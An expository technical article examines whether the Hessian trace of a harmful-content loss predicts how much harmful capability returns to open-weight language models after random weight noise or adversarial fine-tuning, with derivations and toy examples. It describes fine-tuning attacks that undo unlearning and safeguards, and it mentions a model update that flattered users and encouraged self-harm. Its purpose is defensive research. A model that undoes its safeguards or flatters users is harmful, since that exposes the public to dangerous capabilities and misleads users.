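# Does the Hessian trace of the harmful-content loss predict how much harmful capability returns after random weight noise and fine-tuning?

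## What is being predicted, and from what

The Hessian trace of the harmful-content loss summarises how a language model's error on harmful text changes when its weights change. One proposal for making publicly released models safer uses the trace to predict how much harmful capability will survive or return after other people alter the weights. A developer would compute it for several sets of pretrained weights and release the set with the most favourable value. Whether the prediction is any good depends on the model's state at release and on what "return" means.

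### Open weights, and why removed capability comes back

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining sets them by making the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a huge body of text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its release is hard to reverse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download over three million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies.

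Anyone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller dataset they choose. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, count any modification of a model's weights or internal representations as tampering, even when a developer adapts a model to a harmless task and unintentionally weakens its safeguards.

A few defences are built into the model's weights. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Pretraining-data filtering removes harmful text from the corpus before the model is trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text about biology with possible weapons uses and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest.

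A few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning, according to Casper and colleagues. The usual explanation, which *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) takes from mechanistic studies, is that many unlearning methods hide or suppress access to knowledge that is still in the weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues) reports a related finding, that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape on harmful content regardless of the fine-tuning method.

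Filtering should do better, since the model never saw the text, though it still has neighbouring knowledge to build on and an attacker can supply what is missing. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted fine-tuning for a long time, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how much of that resistance comes from the filtering. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, a defence can only increase the amount of fine-tuning or data needed for relearning, the recovery of lost capability through further training.

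### The loss and its curvature

The harmful-content loss is the model's average prediction error over a fixed set of harmful text. At each position, the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its error is −ln p, which is about 0.69 if p is 0.5 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. A low loss means the model predicts such text well.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its first derivatives, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives, which describe how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, the table would have nearly 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to write out.

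With two weights, a and b, everything fits on a line. Take the loss

L(a, b) = 2.5a² + 2ab + b².

The gradient of this loss is (5a + 2b, 2a + 2b), which is zero at the minimum, a = b = 0. The Hessian has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). Its eigenvalues, 6 and 1, are the curvatures of the loss along two perpendicular directions. Moving the weights a distance of 1 from the minimum along the first direction, to a = 2/√5 and b = 1/√5, raises the loss by 3, half of 6. Moving them the same distance along the second, to a = 1/√5 and b = −2/√5, raises it by 0.5, half of 1. The curvature along any other direction is between 1 and 6.

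The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, here 7. It also equals the sum of the diagonal entries, 5 + 2, so one can compute it without knowing the eigenvalues. Dividing the trace by the number of weights, 2, gives the average curvature, 3.5.

The trace is the sum of the curvatures, so it does not show how curvature varies by direction. A loss with curvature 3.5 in both directions has the same trace of 7 but no steep direction. A loss with curvatures 6 and −6 has a trace of zero but is not flat. It bends up in one direction and down in the other, which can happen away from a minimum. The trace also doesn't measure how high the loss is, since adding 10 to L(a, b) everywhere leaves the gradient, the Hessian and the trace unchanged.

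Other summaries of the same table have similar names in the literature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) defines sharpness as the largest eigenvalue, which is 6 in the example. Nguyen and colleagues use the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is also 6 here but would be 1 for the loss with equal curvatures. Results about either measure may not hold for the trace.

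### Two starting states

Discussions of the proposal tend to run together two quite different situations.

In the first case, the model still has the harmful capability, as a model pretrained on unfiltered text ordinarily does. Its harmful-content loss is low, and its weights are near a minimum of that loss, where the gradient is small and the curvatures are mostly positive. They are not exactly at the minimum because pretraining lowers the average loss on the entire corpus, and the best weights for the harmful part alone would be slightly different. Since the capability is still present, the question is how much of it survives when the weights change, not how much returns.

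A model with refusal training usually belongs in this group too, because it still has the knowledge but has been trained not to share it. Its loss may be high if the harmful text consists of compliant answers to harmful requests, since it assigns those answers low probability, but could still be low on plain technical prose about the same subject. The choice of text therefore partly determines which group a model appears to belong to.

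In the second situation, an intervention has removed or suppressed the capability, or the model never learned it. The harmful-content loss is high and the weights are not near its minimum. The gradient may be large, or it may be small because the model is on a plateau, where the loss is high but flat. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately build such plateaus around a safety-trained model, and they prove an inequality that shows why a small gradient is weak evidence that the model is close to the harmful optimum. If every curvature lies between a smallest value m and a largest value M, both positive, and the gradient has length g, then the gap between the current loss and the lowest achievable loss is at least g²/2M and at most g²/2m. In the two-weight example, with g = 1, the gap is between 1/12 and 1/2. If the smallest curvature were 0.001 instead of 1, the upper limit would be 500. Real language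 models do not satisfy the assumption that all curvatures are positive, so the guarantee is even weaker for them.

A small trace is also ambiguous, because it can occur both in a wide basin where the harmful-content loss is low and on a plateau where it is high. Comparing traces across models therefore requires knowing each model's loss as well.

### Three outcomes

The simplest thing to predict is the change in harmful-content loss right after a researcher adds random noise to the weights. Noise is a convenient stand-in for weight changes whose direction nobody can foresee, though few attackers would add it themselves. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), a comparison of two training algorithms, credits earlier work by Springer and colleagues with showing that noise reproduces the main trends in what models forget after fine-tuning. The same paper distinguishes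 the rise in loss from the total loss after noise, which is the starting loss plus the rise. For example, a hypothetical model whose loss goes from 2.0 to 2.3 has a larger rise than one whose loss goes from 2.4 to 2.5, but it still predicts the text better because its total loss is lower.

The next quantity is the test score right after noise. Harmful capability means what a model can do with harmful knowledge, and it is commonly measured with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes WMDP as 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, so even a perfect score is indirect evidence of danger.

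Loss and multiple-choice score don't always move together. The loss averages over every token in a text, most of them ordinary words, and responds to any change in probability. The score depends only on which option is most probable. For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.26 and the other three 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 gets the question right. If the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.9, the loss on that answer falls from 1.35 to 0.11, but the score stays the same. If it instead falls to 0.24 while another option rises to 0.27, the loss rises only to 1.43, but the model now gets the question wrong.

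Scores on the test can also rise without the model knowing much more biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, while guessing at random among the four options would get 25%. They therefore used two cleaned-up versions. One keeps 868 questions that three other models could not all answer from the options alone. The other, a cloze version, scores each answer separately so that the model never sees the options side by side. The two versions sometimes gave different results. Attacks on the filtered models' internal activations were surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version but failed on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple choice.

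An attacker cares most about how many training steps it takes to reach a given score. Rosati and colleagues define this in terms of loss, as the smallest number of updates after which the expected loss on the attacker's data is at or below a chosen threshold. The definition must also specify which weights the attacker trains, with what algorithm and what step size. Some of their experiments use a test score instead of the loss.

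Their toy model, which has one weight, shows how far the outcomes can diverge. The model outputs its weight w, the harmful answer is 1, and the loss on the harmful example is ½(w − 1)². The weight starts at 0, and the model trains once on the harmful example and once on each of three harmless examples whose answer is 0, with a step size of 0.5. If the harmful example comes last, w ends at 0.5. If it comes first, the harmless examples shrink w to 0.0625, and the loss is then nearly as high as the untrained model's 0.5. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so both models have a Hessian trace of 1. We then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to w and test only whether w has the right sign.

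| | Harmful example last (w = 0.5) | Harmful example first (w = 0.0625) |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 1 | 1 |
| Loss before noise | 0.125 | 0.439 |
| Average rise in loss from noise | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Sign correct before noise | yes | yes |
| Sign correct after noise | practically always | about 73% of the time |
| Fine-tuning steps to a loss of 0.01 (step size 0.5) | 2 | 3 |

The trace predicts the first outcome exactly but gives no information about the other two. This toy example uses a squared-error loss and proves only that such cases exist. In a similar example for the "never learned" state, Rosati and colleagues take an input x that is either 1 or −1, a target equal to x, and a model that outputs ax. The model starts with a = 0, so its output carries no information about the target. One gradient step of size 1 sets a to 1 and the loss to zero.

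In real models too, high loss does not reliably mean slow recovery. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, after various unlearning treatments. Eight of these initially scored 20% to 33% on the WMDP biology questions, and at a learning rate (step size) of 3 × 10⁻⁵ they passed 60% within about 20 to 66 steps on average. At a rate thirty times smaller, six of the eight were still below 60% after 510 steps, so the number of steps to recovery depends on the attack as well as the weights.

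Tamirisa and colleagues ran into the same problem while designing a defence. When they trained a model to maximise the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and stayed low afterwards. The number of steps is also only one measure of how much an attack requires. Casper and colleagues list tokens, compute and effort as others, and note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

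### The claim under test

The claim depends on whether the models still have the harmful capability. If two models have it and predict harmful text equally well, the one with the larger trace should lose more of it when random noise or fine-tuning on other data changes the weights. If two models lack it, the trace at release should predict which will regain more of it from noise, and which will need fewer steps of fine-tuning on harmful text to reach a given score.

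The second claim has a problem even before any experiment, because it is not obvious which value of the trace a developer should want. Small isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, changes the loss on average by half that variance times the trace, whether or not the model is near a minimum. A positive trace therefore predicts that noise will push an already high loss higher. For fine-tuning, existing defences take opposite approaches to curvature. Nguyen and colleagues describe some that try to slow an attacker by making the condition number of the harmful loss large, and others that try to make unlearning last by using sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours flat regions.

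Some of the evidence on both claims is mathematical and holds under its assumptions, and some concerns whether anyone can estimate a large model's trace accurately enough to use it. Experiments on general capability come closest to testing the first claim. For example, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to pretrained weights and separately measures how much of the original skill fine-tuned models retain. Experiments on harmful and unlearned knowledge bear on the second claim, but mostly use measures of curvature other than the trace. No published study appears to have measured the trace of the harmful-content loss on many pretrained models and then compared it with how much harmful capability returned.

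## Random weight noise: why the expected change in loss depends on the trace

Small isotropic noise changes a loss on average by approximately half the noise variance times the trace of the Hessian. This follows from a short calculation that applies to any smooth loss, including the harmful-content loss.

### The derivation

Write w for the list of the model's d weights, L(w) for the harmful-content loss, g for its gradient and H for its Hessian. The noise is a list of d random numbers, e₁ to e_d, each drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance s². For small noise, Taylor's theorem gives the new loss as approximately

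L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ.

Now average over many draws of the noise. In the linear sum, each eᵢ is as likely to be positive as negative, so gᵢeᵢ averages to zero however large gᵢ is. For this reason the result doesn't require the model to be at a minimum. In the quadratic sum, the terms that pair two different weights also average to zero, because their noise values are independent. Only the diagonal terms are left, and the average of eᵢ² is s². Hence

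average change in loss ≈ (s²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = (s²/2) × trace.

In the two-weight example above, where the trace is 7, noise with s = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.035 on average. This average increase is the same from any starting point because the loss is exactly quadratic.

*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) mistakenly omits the factor of ½ from the formula. This doubles the predicted rise in loss but doesn't change how models rank.

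Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked the formula on real networks. They fine-tuned networks in three settings, added Gaussian noise to the final weights 100 times, and compared the average rise in training loss with half the noise variance times the measured trace. The two differed by less than 3%. This was a favourable test because they measured the same loss they had just trained the networks on.

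### When the noise is too large

The next terms in the expansion involve products of three noise values, which also average to zero. Products of four do not, provided the four weights match up in pairs. There are three ways to pair them and the Taylor coefficient is 1/24, so the first correction to the formula is

(s⁴/8) Σᵢⱼ ∂⁴L/∂wᵢ²∂wⱼ².

Each entry in the sum is a fourth derivative, taken twice in weight i and twice in weight j. The sum measures how the trace curves around the current weights. If the trace tends to grow as the weights move away, noise raises the expected loss more than the simple formula predicts, and less if the trace tends to shrink. Ignoring signs, the correction is as large as the main term when s² equals four times the trace divided by the sum.

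The fourth-order term can also be the only term. For example, the loss w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so the trace formula predicts no rise, but Gaussian noise with standard deviation s raises the loss by 3s⁴ on average. Similar cases may be common in neural networks. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, point out that symmetries and redundant weights usually make a network's loss not locally quadratic in some directions.

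Whether noise counts as small depends on the number of weights as well as on s. For example, the made-up loss L = 1 − exp(−‖w‖²/2), where w has 1,000 weights and ‖w‖ is its length, is zero at w = 0 and never exceeds 1. Its trace at w = 0 is 1,000. With s = 0.01, the formula gives a rise of 0.0500, and the true average is 0.0488. With s = 0.1, the formula gives 5, which is impossible, and the true average is 0.993. Adding the correction, which is −12.5, makes the estimate worse. The noise in each weight is still modest at s = 0.1, but together the 1,000 changes move the weights a distance of about 3.2. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, noise with s = 0.001 moves them about 83.

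Actual losses can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. In *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Li and Zhan (2024) plotted the losses of image classifiers along random directions and mostly found smooth curves that rise on both sides. But in one older type of network, noise could raise the loss to around 100,000. They also found that the second-order approximation worked poorly where the weights had moved so far that they resembled those of an untrained network.

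For Gaussian noise and a sufficiently smooth loss, the expected change in loss can also be written exactly. Adding noise of variance s² is equivalent to adding many tiny independent noises in succession, each of which changes the average loss by half its own variance times the trace at the current weights. The total expected change is therefore half of s² times the average trace over noisy copies of the model, with every noise variance from zero to s². Two models with the same trace at release can therefore have different expected changes in loss under heavier noise if their traces change differently as the weights move away from their released values.

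### Noise of a fixed length

Some researchers fix the total length r of the noise and randomise only its direction. Each weight then receives a squared change of r²/d on average, and the same argument gives an average change in loss of

(r²/2d) × trace.

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, derive this version for weights at a minimum.

The two kinds of noise are nearly interchangeable in a large model. If u is a list of d Gaussian numbers with variance 1, its squared length averages d and the fourth power of its length averages d(d + 2). *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) uses these moments for a related calculation. The squared length therefore has a variance of d(d + 2) − d² = 2d, so its standard deviation is √(2/d) times its average, or 4.5% for 1,000 weights and about 0.002% for 6.9 billion. Setting r² =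 s²d converts one formula into the other.

When comparing models of different sizes, it matters whether the noise has a fixed variance per weight or a fixed total length. The expected change in loss depends on the trace in the first case and on the average curvature, trace/d, in the second, where d is the number of weights. A larger model could have a higher trace but a lower average curvature than a smaller one.

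### Noise scaled to each layer

Adding noise of the same size to every weight is also questionable when some layers have much larger weights than others. Zhang and colleagues give a general formula for noise with mean zero and covariances Cᵢⱼ between weights i and j. The average change in loss is ½ Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼHᵢⱼ to second order. If the noise is independent and has the same variance in every weight, this is again proportional to the trace.

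Suppose instead that the noise in each layer is proportional to the layer's norm, the length of its list of weights. Layer k has dₖ weights and norm Nₖ, and each of its weights gets noise with standard deviation cNₖ/√dₖ, so that the noise in the layer is about a fraction c as long as the layer's weights. The average change in loss is then

(c²/2) Σₖ (Nₖ²/dₖ) × Tₖ,

where Tₖ is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for that layer. This is a weighted sum of layer traces, and each weighting factor is the layer's mean squared weight. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, used another variant in their noise experiments on language models: they scaled the noise by the covariance of the random distribution that had supplied the weights' starting values.

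A two-layer toy network shows the effect of scaling the noise to each weight's size. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². It produces the same outputs and has zero loss at both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1. The Hessian trace is a² + b², which is 2 at the first setting and 100.01 at the second, so adding equal noise to both weights raises the loss about 50 times as much on average at the second. If the noise in each weight instead has a standard deviation of c times the weight's size, the average rise is about c² at both settings.

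Cullen and colleagues note that Hessian-based measures of flatness generally have this weakness, because they change when someone rewrites the same function with different weights. A developer who compares pretrained models by their plain traces may therefore be comparing the scales of their layers. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the noise represents. If it represents changes that don't grow with the weights, the model with a = 10 and b = 0.1 really is more fragile.

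### How far one draw can be from the average

A released model receives particular changes, and the trace describes only the average over many possible ones. The variance of the change in loss is

s²‖g‖² + (s⁴/2) × trace(H²),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and trace(H²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The linear term of the expansion supplies the first part and the quadratic term supplies the second. They don't interact, because products of three noise values average to zero. For a quadratic loss the formula is exact. For other losses it gives the leading contribution of each term, and there is a further contribution of order s⁴ if the gradient is not zero and the trace changes along it. Li and colleagues print a similar formula with some wrong powers of the noise scale.

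If a model with 1,000 weights is at a minimum of the loss, and the Hessian there has ten eigenvalues of 50 and 990 of 0.01, the trace is 500 + 9.9 = 509.9. With s = 0.01, the average rise in loss is 0.00005 × 509.9, about 0.0255. The squared eigenvalues sum to just over 25,000, so the variance is about 0.000125 and the standard deviation about 0.011. If the loss is quadratic, about nine in ten noise draws raise it by 0.010 to 0.046.

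The spread is this wide because ten directions supply 98% of the trace, so the rise depends on how much of the noise falls along them. If all 1,000 eigenvalues were 0.5099, the trace and the average rise would be the same, but the standard deviation would be only 0.0011. The trace therefore predicts the effect of a single draw better when many directions share the curvature. A deliberate change to the weights can be aimed along the steep directions. A change of length 0.316, the typical length of the noise in this example, would raise the loss by 2.5 along one of the ten steep directions, or 98 times the average rise from noise.

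Away from a minimum, the gradient makes the change in loss vary more between draws. If the Hessian is the same but the gradient has length 10, the average rise is still 0.0255, but the standard deviation grows to about 0.1, and roughly 40% of draws lower the loss. The linear term is proportional to s and the quadratic term to s², so the average rise exceeds the standard deviation due to the gradient only when s is above about 2‖g‖/trace, here 0.04. Li and colleagues saw this pattern when they sampled 100 random directions around their classifiers. With noise of 0.001 per weight, the changes in loss were centred close to zero, and with noise of 0.01, nearly all were positive.

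### From loss to test score

A rise of 0.0255 in loss is also small in practical terms. It means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next tokens in the text falls by 2.5%. That alone might not change any answers on a multiple-choice test such as WMDP.

The score depends on the margin, which is the log probability of the correct option minus the log probability of the most probable wrong option. To first order, noise shifts the margin by a Gaussian amount whose standard deviation is s times the length of the margin's gradient. If the two options have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.25, the margin is 0.039, and noise that shifts it with a standard deviation of 0.05 reverses their order about 22% of the time. The same noise would practically never reverse the order if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.03.

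The drop in a test score thus depends on the margins and on first derivatives, neither of which appears in the trace of the harmful-content loss. A larger trace may still go with a larger drop, if models whose loss is more sensitive to noise also tend to have more sensitive scores, but that would have to be tested. The theorem is also most reliable for small noise, which removes little of the capability. Ruining a model's harmful capability would take larger changes, for which the curvature at the starting point may be a poor guide.

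### When noise damages harmful capability and when it restores it

If the trace is positive, noise raises the harmful-content loss on average, so the model predicts harmful text less well. Noise lowers the loss on average only if the trace is negative.

The trace can't be negative at a minimum. A negative eigenvalue would mean that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so a small step that way would reduce it. A model that still has the capability is close to a minimum, so we would expect a positive trace. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the trace was almost always positive throughout training. The image classifiers they examined had many eigenvalues near zero and a few large positive ones, and the most negative eigenvalue moved towards zero during training.

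For models with the capability, a larger trace predicts more damage from small noise if their starting losses are equal. If the starting losses differ, the ranking depends on the amount of noise. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.00 and a trace of 5,000, and another has a loss of 2.05 and a trace of 3,000. Their expected losses are equal when s² is 0.00005, or s is about 0.007. With less noise, the model with the larger trace predicts the harmful text better.

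The sign of the trace is harder to determine for a model that has lost the capability or never had it. Dauphin and colleagues split the Hessian into two parts. The Gauss-Newton part is the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs changed linearly with its weights. For next-token prediction, it is never negative in any direction. The other part, which they call the nonlinear modeling error, multiplies the curvature of each output by the error in that output. It can have either sign, and it is zero if the model fits the data perfectly. The errors are large when the model predicts harmful text badly, so this part could make the trace negative.

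A model with a single weight, w, can have a negative Hessian trace. Suppose it gives the harmful token the probability 1/(1 + exp(4 − w²)), and unlearning has set w to 0. The probability is then 1.8% and the loss is 4.018. The gradient is zero, but moving w in either direction makes the harmful token more likely. The trace is just the second derivative, −1.96, so noise with standard deviation s = 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.01 on average. This restores only a little capability, with the typical probability rising from 1.80% to 1.82%.

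Something similar could happen in a real network that uses GELU, a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step each unit applies to its input). GELU has a shallow dip, and if a unit's input is at the bottom of the dip, moving that input in either direction raises the unit's output.

Dauphin and colleagues show that with ReLU, an activation function made of two straight pieces, the nonlinear part has zeros on its diagonal in practice, so the computed trace of such a network cannot be negative under this loss. The toy network with loss ½(ab − 1)² behaves the same way, because its output is linear in each weight separately. At a = b = 0 its loss is high and its curvatures are 1 and −1, so its trace is zero. Some draws of noise bring the product ab closer to 1 and others push it further away, and the fourth-order term makes the average loss rise by s⁴/2. Noise can also push a ReLU unit across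 the kink where its two pieces meet, an effect that derivatives at the starting point don't capture.

A network's output layer contributes a positive amount to the trace in almost any state. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature*, measured the trace for an image classifier's loss on one chosen class of images, much as a developer would measure it on harmful text. They considered only the weights of the final linear layer, for which the trace on each image is exactly the squared length of the layer's input times (1 − Σⱼpⱼ²), where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. This last factor is close to zero if the model is confident and close to 1 if it spreads its prediction over many classes. It doesn't depend on the correct answer, so it is as small for a confidently wrong model as for a confidently right one.

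The same algebra applies to a language model whose output layer has its own weights. If unlearning leaves the model uncertain about harmful text, this layer adds a positive amount to the trace. Noise would then restore harmful capability on average only if the other layers' total contribution were negative and large enough to outweigh it, and the theory does not determine whether it is.

The nonlinear part may not be negligible. When Dauphin and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, penalising only the Gauss-Newton trace improved accuracy by 1.6%, while penalising the full trace, which includes the nonlinear part, helped little. A developer who estimates only the Gauss-Newton part will also get a positive number even where the full trace is negative, and so would miss the case in which noise restores capability.

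Even when the trace is positive, a particular draw of noise can restore some capability if the gradient is large. But noise is a very inefficient way to do it, because almost all of the noise is perpendicular to the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Li and colleagues found that the angles between random directions and downhill ones were between about 89.75 and 90.25 degrees. They then picked the best aligned of 100 random directions and moved ten times as far along it as along the gradient direction, but the loss barely fell.

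To first order, noise with standard deviation s typically raises or lowers the loss by s‖g‖. A step of the same length along the negative gradient lowers it √d times as much, or about 83,000 times as much for 6.9 billion weights. A single gradient step solves the "never learned" toy model of Rosati and colleagues. The trace in that model is 1, so noise raises the loss by s²/2 on average.

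## Fine-tuning: what else decides how fast harmful capability returns

The trace formula works for random noise because the noise has no preferred direction, so the slope of the harmful-content loss averages out. In fine-tuning, each step follows the gradient of some loss, so the slope no longer averages out, and the relevant curvature is along the path the weights take.

### One gradient step

A gradient-descent step of size h on the harmful-content loss changes the weights by −hg. Putting this in place of the noise in the Taylor expansion gives

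change in loss ≈ −h‖g‖² + (h²/2) gᵀHg,

where gᵀHg is the sum of gᵢHᵢⱼgⱼ over all pairs of weights. Dividing gᵀHg by ‖g‖² gives c, the directional curvature along the gradient. If c is positive, the step lowers the loss as long as h is below 2/c. The best choice, h = 1/c, lowers it by ‖g‖²/2c. The trace does not appear.

In the two-weight example, the trace is 7 everywhere. Suppose the weights start at a distance of 1 from the minimum along the steep direction. The loss is 3, the gradient has length 6 and c is 6, so one step with h = 1/6 reduces the loss to 0. If they start at the same distance along the shallow direction, the loss is 0.5, the gradient has length 1 and c is 1, so a step with the same h only reduces the loss to 0.35.

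Near a minimum, the gradient equals the Hessian times the displacement from the minimum, so it is largest along the steep directions. The trace would matter if the gradient instead pointed in a random direction relative to the Hessian, because c would then average trace/d. Take the earlier loss with 1,000 weights, ten curvatures of 50 and 990 of 0.01. The average curvature is 0.51, but after random noise has moved the weights off the minimum, the curvature along the gradient is almost always close to 50. An attacker who set h to 1/0.51, or about 2, would overshoot badly, since any step size above 0.04 makes the loss grow along the steep directions.

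Fine-tuning on other data follows a different gradient, q, and changes the harmful-content loss by −h(g·q) + (h²/2) qᵀHq. If the model still has the harmful capability, g is close to zero and only the second term matters. A step of length r then raises the harmful-content loss by r²/2 times its curvature along q. This is the formula for noise of fixed length, with the curvature along q replacing trace/d. How much capability remains after harmless fine-tuning therefore depends on whether q points in directions where the harmful-content loss has high curvature. If the model lacks the capability, g may be large, and training on apparently harmless data can restore some of it whenever the two gradients point in similar directions.

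### Noise followed by fine-tuning

The trace does predict the starting point in one case. Suppose that a model sits at the minimum of a quadratic harmful-content loss, someone adds isotropic noise with variance s², and an attacker then repairs the damage by gradient descent on harmful text. Write λ₁ to λ_d for the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Along the i-th principal direction, a displacement x produces a gradient of λᵢx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − hλᵢ. The noise gives x² an average of s². After t steps, the expected excess loss (the loss above its minimum) is therefore

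(s²/2) Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − hλᵢ)²ᵗ.

At t = 0 this is half the noise variance times the trace, and at every later step it is a different function of the eigenvalues. The framework comes from *Average-case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation* (2020), which uses gradient descent as a worked example. *Only Tails Matter* (Cunha, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) states the result for a broad class of methods that combine past gradients. It averages over the eigenvalues, so its result has to be multiplied by the number of weights to get the sum used here.

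The table applies the formula to three losses with 1,001 weights each. The noise has s = 0.01, and h is the reciprocal of the largest curvature.

| Curvatures | Trace | Excess loss after noise | Step size | After 1 step | After 348 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 200, the rest 0 | 200 | 0.0100 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| One of 100, the rest 0.1 | 200 | 0.0100 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| All 100 | 100,100 | 5.005 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

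The first two losses have the same trace, and noise damages them equally. One fine-tuning step repairs the first completely. In the second, one step removes the half of the excess loss that comes from the steep direction. The displacement along each of the other 1,000 directions shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so the remaining excess takes another 347 steps to halve. The third loss has a trace 500 times as large, and noise damages it 500 times as much, but one step repairs it too.

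After t steps, directions with a curvature of about 1/(h(2t + 1)) contribute most to the remaining excess. For h = 0.01 and t = 347, that is 0.14. Steeper directions have already recovered, and much shallower ones never added much loss. As an attack goes on, the remaining excess comes to depend on how many directions have small curvatures, and these add little to the trace.

Cunha and colleagues work out how fast gradient descent reduces the expected excess in the long run. After t steps, the expected excess is proportional to t^(−3/2) for one common pattern with many eigenvalues near zero, and to t^(−5/2) for a pattern with fewer. Taking 100 times as many steps therefore reduces it by a factor of 1,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second.

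### When the capability is missing from the start

Unlearning moves the weights in non-random directions, and a model that never learned the harmful material was never at the minimum of the harmful-content loss. Even if that loss is quadratic, predicting how fast such a model gains harmful capability during fine-tuning requires its actual displacement from the minimum along each principal direction of the Hessian.

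If the second loss in the table has an excess of 1 at release, how fast it recovers depends on the direction of the displacement. If the whole displacement lies along the steep direction, the weights are only 0.14 from the minimum, the gradient has length 14, and one gradient step with step size 0.01 removes the whole excess. If it lies along one of the shallow directions, the weights are 4.5 from the minimum, the gradient has length 0.45, and the excess takes 347 steps to halve. The starting loss and the Hessian are the same in both cases, so neither the trace nor any other summary of the Hessian can distinguish them, but the length of the gradient can.

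Assuming a quadratic loss is generous here because it keeps the Hessian constant. A real network's Hessian may be quite different after a few dozen steps of an attacker's fine-tuning than it was at release.

### The largest eigenvalue and the condition number

Gradient descent with step size h on a quadratic is stable only if 1 − hλ lies between −1 and 1 for every Hessian eigenvalue λ. The step size must therefore stay below 2/M, where M is the largest eigenvalue. The steepest direction thus limits the step size for the shallow directions too. With h = 1/M, each step multiplies the displacement along the shallowest direction by 1 − 1/κ, where κ = M/m is the condition number and m is the smallest eigenvalue.

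Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a defence on this idea in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*. "Immunization" here means pretraining a model so that it is hard to fine-tune on harmful tasks but still useful for others. The paper analyses linear models, in which the Hessian of a squared-error loss is the same at all weights. In deep networks the Hessian changes with the weights, and *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* argues that the protection from a condition-number penalty is not guaranteed to last.

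The supporting theorem also doesn't guarantee a defender slow recovery, because it only limits how badly the attacker can do. For a loss whose curvatures are all positive, the squared distance to the optimum and the excess loss after t steps with h = 1/M are each at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times their starting values. If the condition number κ is 1,000, this limit falls by 0.1% per step, but the attacker may do much better. The second loss in the table has a condition number of 1,000, and its expected excess halves in the first step. The first has an infinite condition number, because 1,000 of its curvatures are zero, yet one step returns it to its minimum. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a large condition number is necessary for slow learning but not sufficient.

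The same problem affects the relearning convergence delay, which Tran and Woo (2026) define in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* as the total excess loss over the whole of relearning. For gradient descent with h = 1/M on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, they prove that this total lies between zero and κ times the starting excess, and they design an unlearning method to raise the upper limit. In the example with a starting excess of 1, the limit is 1,000 wherever the weights start. The actual total, counted step by step, is 1 if the weights are displaced along the steep direction and about 500 if they are displaced along a shallow one. Raising the upper limit therefore does not guarantee a longer delay.

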